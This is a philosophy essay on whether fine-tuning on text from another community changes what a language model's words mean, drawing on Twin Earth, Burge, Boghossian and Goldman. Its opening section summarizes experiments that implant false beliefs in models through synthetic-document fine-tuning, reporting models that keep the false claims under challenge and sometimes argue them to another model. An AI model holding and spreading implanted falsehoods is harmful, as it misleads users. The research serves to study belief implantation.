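Researchers who implant a specific false claim in a model can check what happens to the old belief more directly than they can with premodern astronomy texts, whose writers had no single claim they wanted readers to accept. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They tested 24 claims,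 from plausible ones about recent events to obvious falsehoods.

The fine-tuned models generally used the false claims where they were relevant. For example, a model asked to write code for a smart oven could set the wrong temperature. Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models by telling them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should rely on common sense, and by having another model argue against the claim over several turns. The models mostly stuck to the false claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

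Fine-tuning instilled obvious falsehoods less firmly. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies divides the force by eight instead of four. It used this law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it identified the law as false.

The gravity model seems to have kept the old physics, added a new one, and used one or the other depending on the task. The composition of water is at least as familiar as the law of gravity, so a model fine-tuned on a modest amount of Twin Earth chemistry might do the same. It could balance equations with XYZ and then mark "Water is XYZ" as an error in someone else's essay. A large body of real chemistry might be harder to override than 40,000 invented documents.

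The cake model is better evidence for replacement. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a statement as true. For most kinds of claim, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. If the model had only added the false claim to what it knew, the probes might still have classified the original fact as true. But in a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes to detect any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real facts, and found one for all but the most plausible falsehoods. As they note, this needn't mean that the model disbelieved the less plausible ones. The probes may have detected other differences, such as the invented documents' greater use of words that express surprise.

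Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, built a model in which context clearly selects what the model asserts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim in a marked place in the prompt, and then put new false claims in that place. On simple questions, the original model acted on such a claim without mentioning the prompt as its source 9% of the time, compared with 86% after training on 10,000 claims. They also trained the model to answer as the original would when the prompt contained no claim. So the same model could say that water is H₂O when the prompt contained no claim, and that water is XYZ when the prompt claimed it was.

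However, their method supplies the false claim in the prompt, so this isn't a case of one word with two stored contents. Sutradhar and Roger also fine-tuned separate models on one false claim each, and measured how often words like "false" and "wrong" could be read off a model's middle layers as it answered. These readings still marked other false claims as false, but no longer did so for the claim the model had been trained on, which agrees with the probes.

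### How well addition fits

On balance, these experiments favor addition over replacement. Later senses of words, modern astronomy and ordinary gravity all survived fine-tuning on text that omitted or contradicted them. Whether they appeared often depended on the wording of the question or the kind of task. Replacement fits best where the original fact was minor, such as an oven temperature. A short round of fine-tuning seems unlikely to completely replace the old content of "water", which occurs in every kind of text and has thousands of connections with other words. The pattern also fits Jackman's view that what a word refers to can vary with context.

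Ludlow could accept all of this and still defend replacement. If the current environment determines the content of every word, then the patterns that survive fine-tuning also have new content. The model could produce the same sentence about steam engines as it would have before fine-tuning, and the sentence could now be about XYZ. In the matching-text case, replacement has to change the content while leaving the output the same. The persistence of old patterns supports addition only on theories, such as Evans's, that tie a word's content to the information behind its use.

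On Evans's own theory, information from two sources can also leave a word referring to neither. To choose between addition and indeterminacy, we need to know how well context separates the two contents. It separates them quite well when a gravity model solves a problem in one conversation and criticizes a textbook in another, but less well when a model explains the Sun's path by the Earth's motion in the middle of a medieval-sounding treatise. With matching text, context often can't separate them at all. A recipe that could have come from either planet gives the model no reason to produce one content instead of the other, so indeterminacy is at least as plausible there as addition.

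These results give little support to the disjunctive reading. If a model has a single concept covering both liquids, its answers should allow that some water is H₂O and some is XYZ. None of the researchers asked their models a comparable question. The gravity model's answers didn't distinguish two kinds of gravity, but nothing in its documents suggested that there might be two.

### A new belief or a new subject?

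All these experiments used differing text, so a model's new sentences might express new beliefs about the same things or be about something else.

Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but not the Earth, because the Sun and the Moon move against the fixed stars. Suppose a model fine-tuned on their books writes "The Sun is a planet". It may have picked up a false belief about planets in the modern sense. Or it may be using "planet" as Ptolemy's translators do, for anything that wanders across the sky, in which case the sentence is true. We can't determine which by counting how often the model writes the sentence.

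Asking the model whether the new sentence conflicts with an old one won't always show whether it has one concept or two. If it says they conflict, it might have changed its mind about one liquid or might be confusing two. A model with one concept that has changed its mind should reject the old sentence, as the cake model did. A model with two concepts should be able to accept both sentences if it can tell the concepts apart. But on the addition view, the traveler has two concepts and can't tell them apart. If he read "Water is H₂O" and "Water is XYZ", he would be just as sure that one of them was wrong.

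The probes don't help with this either, because they classify a sentence as true or false without identifying which claim it makes. If a probe classified "Water is H₂O" as false after fine-tuning, that result would fit a false belief about H₂O and a true one about XYZ equally well.

The answer depends on where the text came from, and each kind of experiment lacks something that the Twin Earth case has. Nobody who wrote the documents about gravity lived under an inverse cube law. The documents are like the chemistry books of the hoaxers who invented XYZ, so on a causal theory the word "gravity" had nothing new to refer to, and the model was wrong about gravity. Real people wrote the old astronomy books, but they lived under our own Sun and Moon. Their text could give a model's words an older meaning but, for most of the things they wrote about, not a different object to refer to.

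An experiment could test this with a word that two real communities apply to different things. "Robin", for example, refers to a large thrush in America and a much smaller bird in Britain. A developer could pretrain a model on American text, fine-tune it on British books about garden birds, and compare it with a model trained only on British text. If the fine-tuned model still mentioned the American bird's pale blue eggs in some contexts, that would be further evidence that old information survives. If it wrote "Robins are about 14 centimeters long", the sentence would be true of the British bird but false of the American one, so we would still have to decide which bird "robins" referred to.

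## Does a switched model know what its words mean?

Someone with access to the training records could work out that a model learned the word "water" from writers on two planets, but the traveler has no such records, so it is unclear whether he knows what he is thinking. People ordinarily seem to know this without investigating anything. A woman who thinks that water is wet doesn't have to test the liquid in her glass to know what she is thinking. Externalism seems to threaten this kind of knowledge because it makes the content of her thought depend partly on what is in the glass.

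If the traveler doesn't know what he is thinking, the fine-tuned model probably doesn't know what its words mean, since it has even less information.

### The argument from discrimination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that we can set out in three steps:

1. The traveler cannot tell by reflection whether his thought is about water or twin water.
2. If he cannot tell this by reflection, he does not know by reflection what his thought is.
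3. So he does not know by reflection what his thought is.

Externalists have to accept step 1. Boghossian supports it by imagining a country where all coins look alike and a coin's value depends on which mint made it. Nobody could tell what a coin was worth by looking at it, however closely. In the matching-text case, the two models with identical weights are like two of these coins.

Step 2 is more controversial. The philosopher Anthony Brueckner defended it in 1990 with an argument that Jackman quotes. Suppose I know that I am thinking that some water is dripping. Then I also know that I am not thinking that some twin water is dripping. But if I were on Twin Earth thinking about twin water, everything would seem just as it does now, so I don't know that I'm not thinking about twin water. Brueckner concludes that I don't know that I am thinking about water. He assumes that a person who knows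 something also knows whatever she can see follows from it.

Jackman replies that he knows his parents when he sees them, although he couldn't tell them from perfect doubles on Twin Earth. In ordinary life, nobody has to rule out such doubles. The traveler's case differs because he really has been moved, which is why Boghossian built his argument on a switch and not just on the possibility of Twin Earth.

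Giving up externalism might not help. Burge's patient thinks he means the same thing by "arthritis" before and after his doctor corrects him. Jackman points out that internalists typically say his concept changed when he accepted the correction, so their view also implies that people can change concepts without noticing. Boghossian adds that if a thought's content depended only on its role in a person's reasoning, looking inward still wouldn't reveal it, because inspecting a single thought doesn't show its role. Likewise, a snapshot of a model's internal activity during one sentence wouldn't show what that activity does in all the other sentences the model could write.

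### Judgments that make themselves true

Burge accepts step 1 and rejects step 2. His argument concerns judgments such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". Nobody can make this judgment without thinking that water is wet, and nothing more is needed for it to be true, so it is true whenever anyone makes it. In the weak sense of "thinking" used here, a person can think that water is wet without believing it.

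After the switch, the traveler's thought that water is wet is about XYZ. His judgment about the thought contains that same thought, so it is about XYZ too. Because the two change together, he can't think about one liquid while judging that he is thinking about the other. He doesn't need to know which planet he is on to know what he is thinking, just as he doesn't need to know how his eyes work to see a tree.

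The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* raises a difficulty about the phrase "with this very thought". If the judgment refers only to itself, that self-reference doesn't explain why the judgment has to match the separate thought that water is wet. The solution is to treat that thought as part of the judgment, much as the sentence "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the words "water is wet".

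Even so, a judgment that is bound to be true may not amount to knowledge. In *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, Mulnix distinguishes two views of what else knowledge requires. On one view, something inside the thinker must justify the belief by ruling out error, and nothing inside the traveler rules out the other liquid. On the other, the belief only has to come from a reliable process, and a process that can't produce a false judgment is perfectly reliable. Mulnix concludes that externalism about content conflicts with most robust accounts of self-knowledge, though she allows that it fits some weaker ones.

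Burge's own answer appeals to critical reasoning, in which people treat their thoughts as reasons and assess them. They couldn't do this without knowing what they were thinking, so Burge holds that they are entitled to their judgments about their thoughts. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke wondered whether such judgments can contribute to critical reasoning only because people are already entitled to them. If so, the entitlement still needs an explanation.

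### Knowledge without any achievement

Boghossian thinks Burge's judgments require too little to explain how people know their own minds. He compares them with "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone thinks it and requires no evidence. A man who woke up in a strange room could think it without knowing where he was. Boghossian calls ordinary knowledge of the world a cognitive achievement because it requires observation or reasoning from observation. Neither "I am here now" nor "I am thinking that water is wet" is an achievement in this sense.

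He argues that real self-knowledge must be an achievement, because people can be better or worse at it. They can pay more or less attention to their thoughts. Adults report their states of mind better than children do, and everyone sometimes misses or misjudges what is going on in their own mind. All this would be hard to explain if thinking a thought were enough to know it.

Burge's judgments also cover very few cases. Someone can judge "I believe that writing requires concentration" without believing it, and can make the same mistake about hopes and fears. Even "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" can be false, since the judgment doesn't contain the earlier thought it is about. Yet Boghossian considers knowing what one has just thought a central case of self-knowledge. He also uses an argument about memory to conclude that Burge's judgments aren't knowledge.

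The course handout *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* questions Boghossian's assumption that knowledge without evidence would have to be complete and free of error. It gives the example of knowledge that doesn't come from experience, such as mathematics. People add numbers in their heads without observing anything, and they still get sums wrong. So people's mistakes about their own minds don't show that they rely on evidence to know them.

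The complaint that Burge's judgments cover few cases is harder to answer, and it matters more for a model because users rarely care what a chatbot is thinking as it writes a particular sentence. They are more likely to ask what it meant two replies ago, or whether it believes what it wrote.

### Knowing a content and comparing two

The philosophers Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens distinguished knowing what one is thinking from knowing how that content compares with others. The traveler might know that he is thinking that water is wet without knowing whether he would have expressed the same content with those words ten years ago. Falvey and Owens called the second kind of knowledge comparative knowledge of content, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that externalists should give it up. On this view, step 1 shows only that the traveler lacks comparative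 knowledge, and step 2 is mistaken because this is different from not knowing what he thinks.

Falvey and Owens also considered a stricter test, on which a person doesn't know something if his grounds would have led him to believe it even if it had been false. If the traveler had been having twin-water thoughts instead of water thoughts, he couldn't have believed that he was having water thoughts, because any judgment he made with the word "water" would have been about twin water. So his judgment about his present thought passes the test, although he can't tell the two thoughts apart.

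Philosophers disagree about how much the loss of comparative knowledge matters. McCullagh (2002), in *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, reports that Falvey and Owens saw no problem in it, while Butler thought it a serious problem for externalism. Boghossian thought it challenged our practice of explaining people's actions by their thoughts. It is certainly a loss for anyone who wants to know whether a model's words have switched, because answering that question requires a comparison that Burge's judgments never supply.

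### Three sentences about "water"

Burge's reply is about thoughts, but Davidson gave a similar one about words. As McCullagh describes Davidson's account, a speaker knows what she is saying if she can state when it would be true. She knows what she means by "Wagner died happy" because she can say that the sentence is true if and only if Wagner died happy. A chatbot can easily produce sentences like this.

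Suppose that the fine-tuned model writes three sentences about its own word. Let R(t) stand for what "water" refers to after t steps of fine-tuning, and read "mean" as "refer to". The conditions under which the sentences are true are then:

- "By 'water' I mean water" is true if R(t) = R(t).
- "By 'water' I mean H₂O" is true if R(t) = H₂O.
- "'Water' means the same for me as before fine-tuning" is true if R(t) = R(0).

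For the matching-text case, the table compares the model with its counterpart trained on the same sentences written on Earth. The results are based on the assumptions that the new content replaces the old, and that "H₂O" keeps its meaning because the recipes and sea stories contain no chemistry.

| Sentence | Text written on Earth | Text from Twin Earth, while "water" partially refers to both liquids | Text from Twin Earth, after a complete switch |
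|---|---|---|---|
| "By 'water' I mean water" | True | True | True |
| "By 'water' I mean H₂O" | True | Neither | False |
| "'Water' means the same for me as before fine-tuning" | True | Arguably false, since the word used to refer to one liquid only | False |

"By 'water' I mean water" stays true even if the reference of "water" changes, because the word appears twice, once in quotation marks and once in ordinary use, and the change affects both. For the same reason, the sentence gives no information about what the word refers to. A program of a few lines could print such a sentence for any noun in a list.

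McCullagh objects that self-knowledge as Davidson and Burge describe it is "entirely too easy". In his example, from Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, a criminal named Perry Smith says that "the ineffable happens", apparently thinking that "ineffable" means something like "unexpected". His accomplice complains that Perry uses fancy words he only half understands. Because Perry is speaking ordinary English, he could truthfully say "By 'ineffable' I mean ineffable", but this wouldn't answer the complaint.

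McCullagh argues that when we say somebody knows what he is saying, we mean to distinguish him from people like Perry. Almost everyone who can talk meets Davidson's and Burge's conditions, so meeting them can't be what we mean. McCullagh suggests that Perry made a statement about the ineffable while trying to express a belief about the unexpected, and that he knows enough to make the statement but not to express a belief with the same content.

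However, if fine-tuning gives "water" a second content alongside the first, a model that says "By 'water' I meant water" could be wrong. It might use "water" for H₂O when it describes a flood from its pretraining text and for XYZ a moment later when it discusses soup. If someone then asked what it had meant in the flood story, the last word of its answer might mean XYZ, although "water" meant H₂O in the story.

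The sentence also doesn't show that a word refers to anything. Nineteenth-century physicists wrote about the luminiferous ether, a medium that they thought carried light. They could have said that by "ether" they meant ether, but there was no such medium. Nuccetelli uses this case in *Knowing that One Knows What One Is Talking About* to argue that externalists can't settle by reflection whether a word refers to a real substance. Someone has to investigate the word's causal history.

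Even before fine-tuning, it takes investigation to know that "By 'water' I mean H₂O" is true. Nobody in 1750 knew enough chemistry to say it, though on Putnam's account it would have been true. Like "Water is H₂O", it becomes false after a complete switch in the matching-text case, because the meaning of "water" changes while that of "H₂O" stays the same.

The sentence about fine-tuning becomes false too, but it has a different truth condition. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on text from Twin Earth and then fine-tunes it on more text from Twin Earth. Its word "water" has always referred to XYZ, so the model would be right to say that the word's meaning hadn't changed but wrong to say that the word meant H₂O.

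To see how badly placed the model is to make the comparison, suppose that someone asks it whether "water" still means the same as before fine-tuning. The switched model and its counterpart have identical weights, so both answer "yes" with the same probability, p, and otherwise "no". The counterpart is right with probability p. The switched model is right with probability 1 − p. Their average accuracy is

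(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2,

whatever p is. If all we know is that the model is one of these two, its answer is worth no more than a coin toss.

### Can anyone state the argument?

The philosopher Gary Ebbs has argued since 1996 that nobody can coherently use the argument from discrimination to doubt what her own words mean. Brueckner disagreed, and in 2012 they published their exchange as a book. Brueckner and Ebbs, in *Debating Self-Knowledge*, call the knowledge in dispute minimal self-knowledge, which is knowing without investigation what thoughts your own utterances express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the exchange by giving the skeptic three premises, which run roughly as follows:

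- (I) If I am on Twin Earth, my sentence "Water is wet" expresses the thought that twin water is wet.
- (II) If I am on Earth, it expresses the thought that water is wet.
- (III) I cannot know by reflection which of these thoughts it expresses.

Ebbs noticed that the skeptic uses the words "water is wet" in stating (II). According to (III), she doesn't know what thought those words express. So she doesn't know what (II) means and can hardly be justified in accepting it.

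Brueckner replied that she doesn't need to know. Whatever "water" refers to, "Water is wet" expresses the thought that water is wet, so she can see that (II) is true without knowing which truth it expresses. She can see that "By 'water' I mean water" is true for the same reason.

Ebbs answered that other words in (II) might have unexpected meanings too. He described a "weird world" in which "water" refers to H₂O as usual, but "Earth" is the name of Twin Earth. (II) is false in that world, because it means that if the skeptic is on Twin Earth, "Water is wet" expresses a thought about H₂O. She can't rule out by reflection that she lives in such a world.

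This world isn't so weird for a model. Writers on Twin Earth presumably call their own planet "Earth". If a word switches after enough uses, and the fine-tuning text names the planet much more often than it mentions water, "Earth" will switch first. For part of the fine-tuning, the model's "Earth" will refer to Twin Earth while its "water" still refers to H₂O. During that time, the model will be wrong if it writes "If all my text had come from Earth, 'water' would mean water", because a model trained only on Twin Earth text would use "water" to refer to XYZ.

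Brueckner next replied with a dilemma that threatens self-knowledge either way. If "Water is wet" expresses the thought the skeptic takes it to express, (II) is true and her original argument stands. If it doesn't, she has a false belief about her own thought, and so doesn't know what it is.

Ebbs then asked what justifies (III). The skeptic accepts it because she thinks her sentence might express a different thought from the one it expresses on Earth. But this assumes (II), which she has already admitted might be false. Brueckner replied to this too, and the two never agreed.

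Ebbs's reply seems to succeed when people apply the argument to themselves, but it does little to answer the argument when it is applied to the model. A researcher on Earth can point out that the model's "water" refers to H₂O or to XYZ depending on where its text came from, and that nothing inside the model shows which. She can say this without doubting what she means by her own word "water". The skeptic, by contrast, had to include herself because she wanted a conclusion about everyone. If Ebbs is right, the model couldn't coherently raise the doubt about its own words, but people could still raise it about the model.

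### Knowing without recognizing

Some philosophers think the argument wrongly treats self-knowledge as a kind of recognition. People recognize a coin by how it looks, so they can't tell it from a coin of another value that looks the same. But if they don't identify their thoughts by any inner sign, it doesn't matter that two thoughts have no sign to distinguish them.

Several accounts describe what happens instead. On expressivist views, a woman who says "I hope it rains" is voicing her hope, not reporting something she has observed in herself. Other views appeal to agency. If someone asks whether she believes it will rain, she makes up her mind by considering the weather, and her answer tells them what she believes.

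A third account treats self-knowledge as a default. *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000) describes a view that the philosopher Crispin Wright finds in Wittgenstein, on which a basic rule for ascribing attitudes to people gives special weight to a person's opinions about her own attitudes, so she doesn't have to be better placed than others to detect them. In the same volume, Peacocke denies that this view is the only option for those who reject both inner observation and inference.

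None of this helps a model much unless it has hopes to express or can make up its mind. The default view looks more promising, because it depends on how people treat a speaker. People often accept what chatbots write about their own meaning, and this could become an established practice. But on Wright's view, the default no longer holds once there is good reason for suspicion. A developer who knew she had fine-tuned a model on text from another planet would have good reason to doubt at least its statement that none of its words had changed meaning.

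### What Burge's reply would require of a model

Burge's reply covers a model only if the model makes judgments. A model can write "I am thinking that water is wet" as a line for a character in a story, so writing the sentence isn't enough. The model must also have a second-order state, meaning a state about its own thought, that reuses the thought's content.

In the written text, this reuse is trivial, because the longer sentence contains the shorter one. Suppose a model has written "I am thinking that" and the software picks the next words at random from the likely ones, such as "water is wet" or "snow is cold". If writing a sentence counted as thinking it, the report would be true whichever words were picked, and random selection would be enough for self-knowledge. So the reuse has to take place in whatever internal states the model has.

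Gibbons offers a causal account that would be easier to apply. He thinks that a conscious thought causes a belief that one is having it, and that the belief inherits its content from the thought. He compares this with a man walking around his kitchen, who counts as looking for water because thoughts about water cause his behavior. The man doesn't have to check the content of those thoughts first. The account works the same way whether chemistry, other people or the brain gave the original thought its content.

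Gibbons also says that a belief about a thought isn't knowledge unless the thought caused it. If a developer trained a model to end every reply with "I was thinking about water", the sentence would be only a habit, even when it was true. But when a chatbot answers a question about its previous reply, that reply is part of the text it is continuing and helps cause the answer. If "water" had a content in the reply, the same word in the answer could inherit it. The answer "By 'water' I meant water" would then be true even in the story about the flood. This would cover knowledge of what the model has just written, which Burge's judgments leave out.

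Gibbons admits he can't say exactly which kinds of causation pass content on. His account also explains how someone knows the content of a thought, but not how she knows whether she believes, wants or fears it. A model that wrote "I believe that water is wet" might get the content right and still be wrong, because it might have no beliefs. Experiments can test whether a model's reports depend on its internal states, but whether those states are thoughts is partly a philosophical question.

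Burge's appeal to critical reasoning sets a higher standard. A model might reread its own argument, decide that one claim doesn't support the conclusion, and withdraw it. If it treated the claim as a reason, and didn't just produce text that usually follows a weak argument, it would need to know what the claim was. It would then have the entitlement that Burge gives to people. He holds that the traveler keeps this entitlement through his switches, so such a model should keep it through fine-tuning.

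### If models have no thoughts

A model without thoughts can't have minimal self-knowledge, because its sentences don't express any thoughts for it to know about. Its sentences might still have meaning. Brueckner and Ebbs describe Evans's view that a speaker's sentence can express a content that none of the speaker's own mental states has. Evans thought this happened whenever people used public words without fully grasping their content. Brueckner and Ebbs reject the view for people, who they think can have thoughts about water without knowing any chemistry. But the view would fairly describe a model that had no thoughts but whose words got their reference from their history.

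Evans might not have accepted that description. McCullagh quotes his warning against the "mouthpiece syndrome", in which we give meaning to a man's remarks only because we hear someone else speaking through him, as with a messenger who knows nothing about his message. Evans's example was a man who hears people in a pub talking about a certain Louis and repeats their stories a week later. McCullagh objects that this man is quite different from a parrot, since some discoveries about Louis would change what he said. A chatbot can also change its answer during a conversation when a user gives it new information, which makes it more like the man than the parrot.

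If the model's sentences have meaning, we can ask how reliably its sentences about its own words are true without assuming that it knows anything. "By 'water' I mean water" is very reliably true but uninformative. "By 'water' I mean H₂O" is true or false depending on which planet the text came from, and when the two planets' texts match, the model can't adjust its answer to the planet. When the texts differ, the model would probably write "By 'water' I mean XYZ". After a switch, that sentence would be true if Twin Earth's chemists had written the text, but false if the hoaxers had.

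A sentence like "By 'water' I mean the clear liquid that fills lakes and falls as rain" does better than any of these. It is true before the switch, after it, and while the word partially refers to both liquids. It is also informative, because someone who understood "water" as badly as Perry understood "ineffable" would get it wrong. A model that reliably wrote sentences like this would be a good guide to what the two liquids have in common.

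## Does routine retraining make switching a possibility the model must rule out?

People know many things without ruling out every way they could be wrong, as Jackman's example of his parents and their doubles showed. So perhaps people can also know their own thoughts without ruling out a secret move to another planet. This defense depends on such moves being far-fetched. Further training on new text is ordinary for a language model, so the defense may work less well for models than for people.

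### Henry and the barns

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, described a man, Henry, who drives through the countryside naming what he passes. He says "That's a barn", and it is one. He has excellent eyesight and a clear view, so most of us would say he knows it is a barn. But suppose the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry doesn't know about them and hasn't come to one yet, but he would have called a facade a barn too. Most of us would now hesitate to say he knows he is looking at a barn.

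Henry's evidence is the same in both versions. Goldman proposed that a person knows something only if he can tell it apart from every relevant alternative, meaning every competing possibility that should be taken seriously. Henry could have been looking at a facade in either version, but that possibility becomes relevant when there are facades in the district.

Many externalists say the same about thoughts. The rest of us don't have to rule out a secret move to Twin Earth, because nobody has moved us. But the traveler has been moved, and *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible* (Gallegos 2015) quotes Boghossian's point that the traveler's ignorance of this makes no difference. Henry's ignorance of the facades doesn't matter either.

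The philosopher Ted Warfield replied in 1992 that the traveler's ignorance would be local. Barn facades in one district don't stop people elsewhere from recognizing barns. To prove that externalism and self-knowledge are incompatible, Boghossian would need to show that nobody could have self-knowledge if externalism were true, but the switching case describes only one person who lacks it. The case shows at most that externalism doesn't guarantee that everyone knows what they are thinking.

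Warfield's point is sound, but it doesn't help the model fine-tuned on Twin Earth text, which is like Henry in the district with the facades. It might help the counterpart trained on the same sentences written on Earth, depending on how close the Twin Earth text came to being used. Goldman asked whether facades would matter to Henry if they stood only in Sweden, and left the question open. If the counterpart's developer had both sets of text on one disk and picked one at random, a switch seems relevant even though it didn't happen. If only an unrelated company had the Twin Earth text, the case is more like the one where the facades are in Sweden.

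### Chicory and endive

Ludlow answered Warfield by arguing that people undergo real switches all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "chicory" and "endive", which trade meanings between British and American English. What Americans call endive, a pale, tightly packed head of pointed leaves, is chicory in Britain. What Americans often call chicory, a loose head of frilly leaves, is endive in Britain. An American who settled in London could keep using both words and eventually mean the opposite of what she used to mean. (Ludlow himself wrote "arugula" where he should have written "endive", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, so these words are evidently easy to confuse.)

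Ludlow thought that unnoticed switches might be as common as words with several meanings. "Pragmatism", for instance, stands for different doctrines in different philosophical circles, and someone who moves between those circles may not notice the change in meaning. Butler argued that products could cause switches too. If a company makes its cola slightly differently in Europe and America, a regular traveler might acquire two concepts of cola without knowing it. Jackman replies that a brand of cola is whatever that company makes, so a small change in the recipe doesn't produce a second kind. A switch would require an unrelated company using the same name, which is much rarer.

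If switches were common enough, they could threaten knowledge of what words mean, even for words that hadn't switched. Ludlow compared switches to counterfeit coins. Where counterfeits are widespread, a shopkeeper has to consider them even when every coin in the till is real.

The usual objection is that people's moves between groups, such as a week in London or an evening with another circle of philosophers, are mostly too brief to count as slow switches. Warfield added in 1997 that even frequent slow switches wouldn't make externalism and self-knowledge incompatible, since both could still hold in some other possible world. Ludlow thought it would be troubling enough if externalists lacked self-knowledge in the actual world. He seems right that this would matter, but his examples don't show that many people stay in another group long enough, and talk enough about chicory, for their words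 to change meaning.

### A model that learns British cookery

Suppose a developer pretrains a small model on 10¹¹ tokens of mostly American text, then fine-tunes it on 10⁹ tokens of British recipes. "Chicory" appears once in every two million tokens of the general text and once in every 10,000 tokens of the recipes. These figures are invented, but a rare word could easily be much more common in recipes. The model trains on

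10¹¹ / (2 × 10⁶) = 50,000

uses of "chicory" in pretraining and

10⁹ / 10⁴ = 100,000

in fine-tuning. Even if every use counts equally, and all the earlier ones were American, two-thirds of the total are British. When the word was "water", fine-tuning on Twin Earth text supplied only about a thousandth of the uses. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject is therefore most likely to switch words that are rare elsewhere.

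The objection about brief visits is much weaker here. The fine-tuning might take an afternoon, but a person who heard "chicory" once a day would need about 274 years to hear it 100,000 times. The model also stops training on American text when fine-tuning begins, so it doesn't keep moving between the two communities as a frequent flyer does.

The word may still not have switched completely. A third of its uses come from American text, which Evans would probably consider a serious amount of old information. On his view, the word might refer to neither plant. But a model whose word is confused between two plants is no better able to identify which one the word refers to.

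The British recipes also differ from the matching Twin Earth text, because the two plants look different and cooks treat them differently. A recipe for halved, braised chicory is probably British. Other words in a prompt, such as "courgette", can suggest Britain too. If Jackman is right that reference can vary with context, the model's "chicory" might refer to the pale heads in a British recipe and to the frilly leaves in a conversation about an American supermarket.

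This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose someone asks the model for a fact about chicory, with no hint of where she lives, and it answers "Chicory is bitter". Both plants are bitter, so neither the question nor the answer indicates which one is meant. If the model has thoughts at all, the other plant is a relevant alternative, since a large part of the model's training text used the word for that plant. By Goldman's test, the model doesn't know which plant its answer is about.

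### How many words change?

Developers routinely retrain models, but most retraining doesn't change what most words mean. For example, fine-tuning a model on British recipes after American ones wouldn't change what "salt" means, because both use the word for the same thing. And no developer has any text from Twin Earth, so real models don't need to rule out XYZ any more than people do.

Suppose each round of fine-tuning changes the reference of one word in a thousand, chosen independently each time, and a model with 20,000 words goes through five rounds. The chance that a particular word has changed at least once is

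1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%,

which comes to about 100 words altogether. So it is almost certain that some of the model's words have changed, but any given word probably hasn't.

Goldman doesn't say how common barn facades must be before Henry no longer knows that he is looking at a barn, so we can't tell whether one in 200 would be enough. He suggests that people are more likely to treat an alternative as relevant when it is more probable, and that their recent discussions also affect which alternatives they consider. Someone fresh from a class on Descartes may take seriously possibilities that she would normally ignore. Goldman is inclined to think that the meaning of "know" doesn't settle exactly which alternatives count.

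On that view, a developer checking a model for changed words and a cook asking it for a salad could reasonably apply different standards. The developer should also suspect some words more than others. After fine-tuning on British recipes, "chicory" is much more likely than average to have changed meaning, and "carburetor" much less. Routine retraining gives models a general reason for doubt that people mostly lack, but whether a particular switch is relevant depends on the word and the training text.

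### Which principle does the argument need?

Even when an alternative is relevant, the argument still has to say what it takes to rule it out. Gallegos sets out three principles that the philosopher Hamid Vahid's fellow critic of the argument, Morvarid, examined in 2015. Suppose that someone believes *p*, and that *q* is a relevant alternative. Each principle gives a condition under which she doesn't know *p*:

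- Her evidence for *p* is compatible with *q*.
- Her justification is such that she would still believe *p* if *q* were true.
- She can't discriminate between the actual situation and one in which *q* is true.

Morvarid rejects the first with an example about twins. Oscar sees Judy sitting on a chair, and her identical twin, Trudy, lives in the same neighborhood. His evidence would have been the same if Trudy had been there instead. Morvarid thinks it is still clear that Oscar knows that she, the girl in front of him, is sitting on a chair.

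The second principle is the stricter test that Falvey and Owens considered, and the traveler's judgment about his present thought passes it. Morvarid objects to the third with an example in which Oscar introduces the name "Sara" for whichever girl is sitting on the chair. Oscar then surely knows that if there is such a girl, she is Sara. Yet if Trudy had been sitting there, a different proposition would have been true, and he couldn't have told the difference. Morvarid concludes that none of the three principles supports the argument.

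Goldman had used the same twins to make nearly the opposite point. In his example, Sam sees Judy in the street and thinks "That's Judy". If he would have thought the same on seeing Trudy, and Trudy is a relevant alternative, he doesn't know that it is Judy. The two examples are compatible because Sam has to identify the woman, whereas Oscar's thought is about whoever is in front of him.

The same distinction applies to the model's sentences about "chicory". "By 'chicory' I mean chicory" is like "Sara is the girl on the chair", since whatever fixes the reference also makes the sentence true. "By 'chicory' I mean the plant with frilly leaves" is like "That's Judy", and could easily be wrong. Morvarid's examples help defend the first sentence, but a user who wanted to know which plant to buy would need the second.

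Gallegos raises a different objection, that Boghossian starts by allowing self-knowledge to be fallible, then demands a stronger kind when he asks the traveler to rule out the twin thought. This seems too quick, because requiring someone to rule out one serious possibility isn't the same as requiring him to be infallible. Henry's knowledge of barns is fallible even where there are no facades, and he still loses it where there are some.

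### Telling the model that it has been fine-tuned

Henry and the traveler don't suspect anything. Goldberg considered a different traveler, who learns about the switches but can't work out which planet's concept he is using. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldberg's argument relies on the principle that a person doesn't know the content of an assertion or belief if she recognizes more than one relevant interpretation of it and has no basis for choosing between them.

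Brueckner replied that such a person may lack only comparative knowledge and can still judge correctly that she is thinking that water is delicious. Goldberg answered that his principle covers only people who recognize the other interpretation as a real possibility, and that even defenders of the relevant alternatives theory should expect those people to rule it out. In *Externalism and authoritative knowledge of content* (2000), Goldberg argued more generally that a true and justified judgment about one's present thought doesn't amount to knowing its content. Brueckner published another rebuttal the same year.

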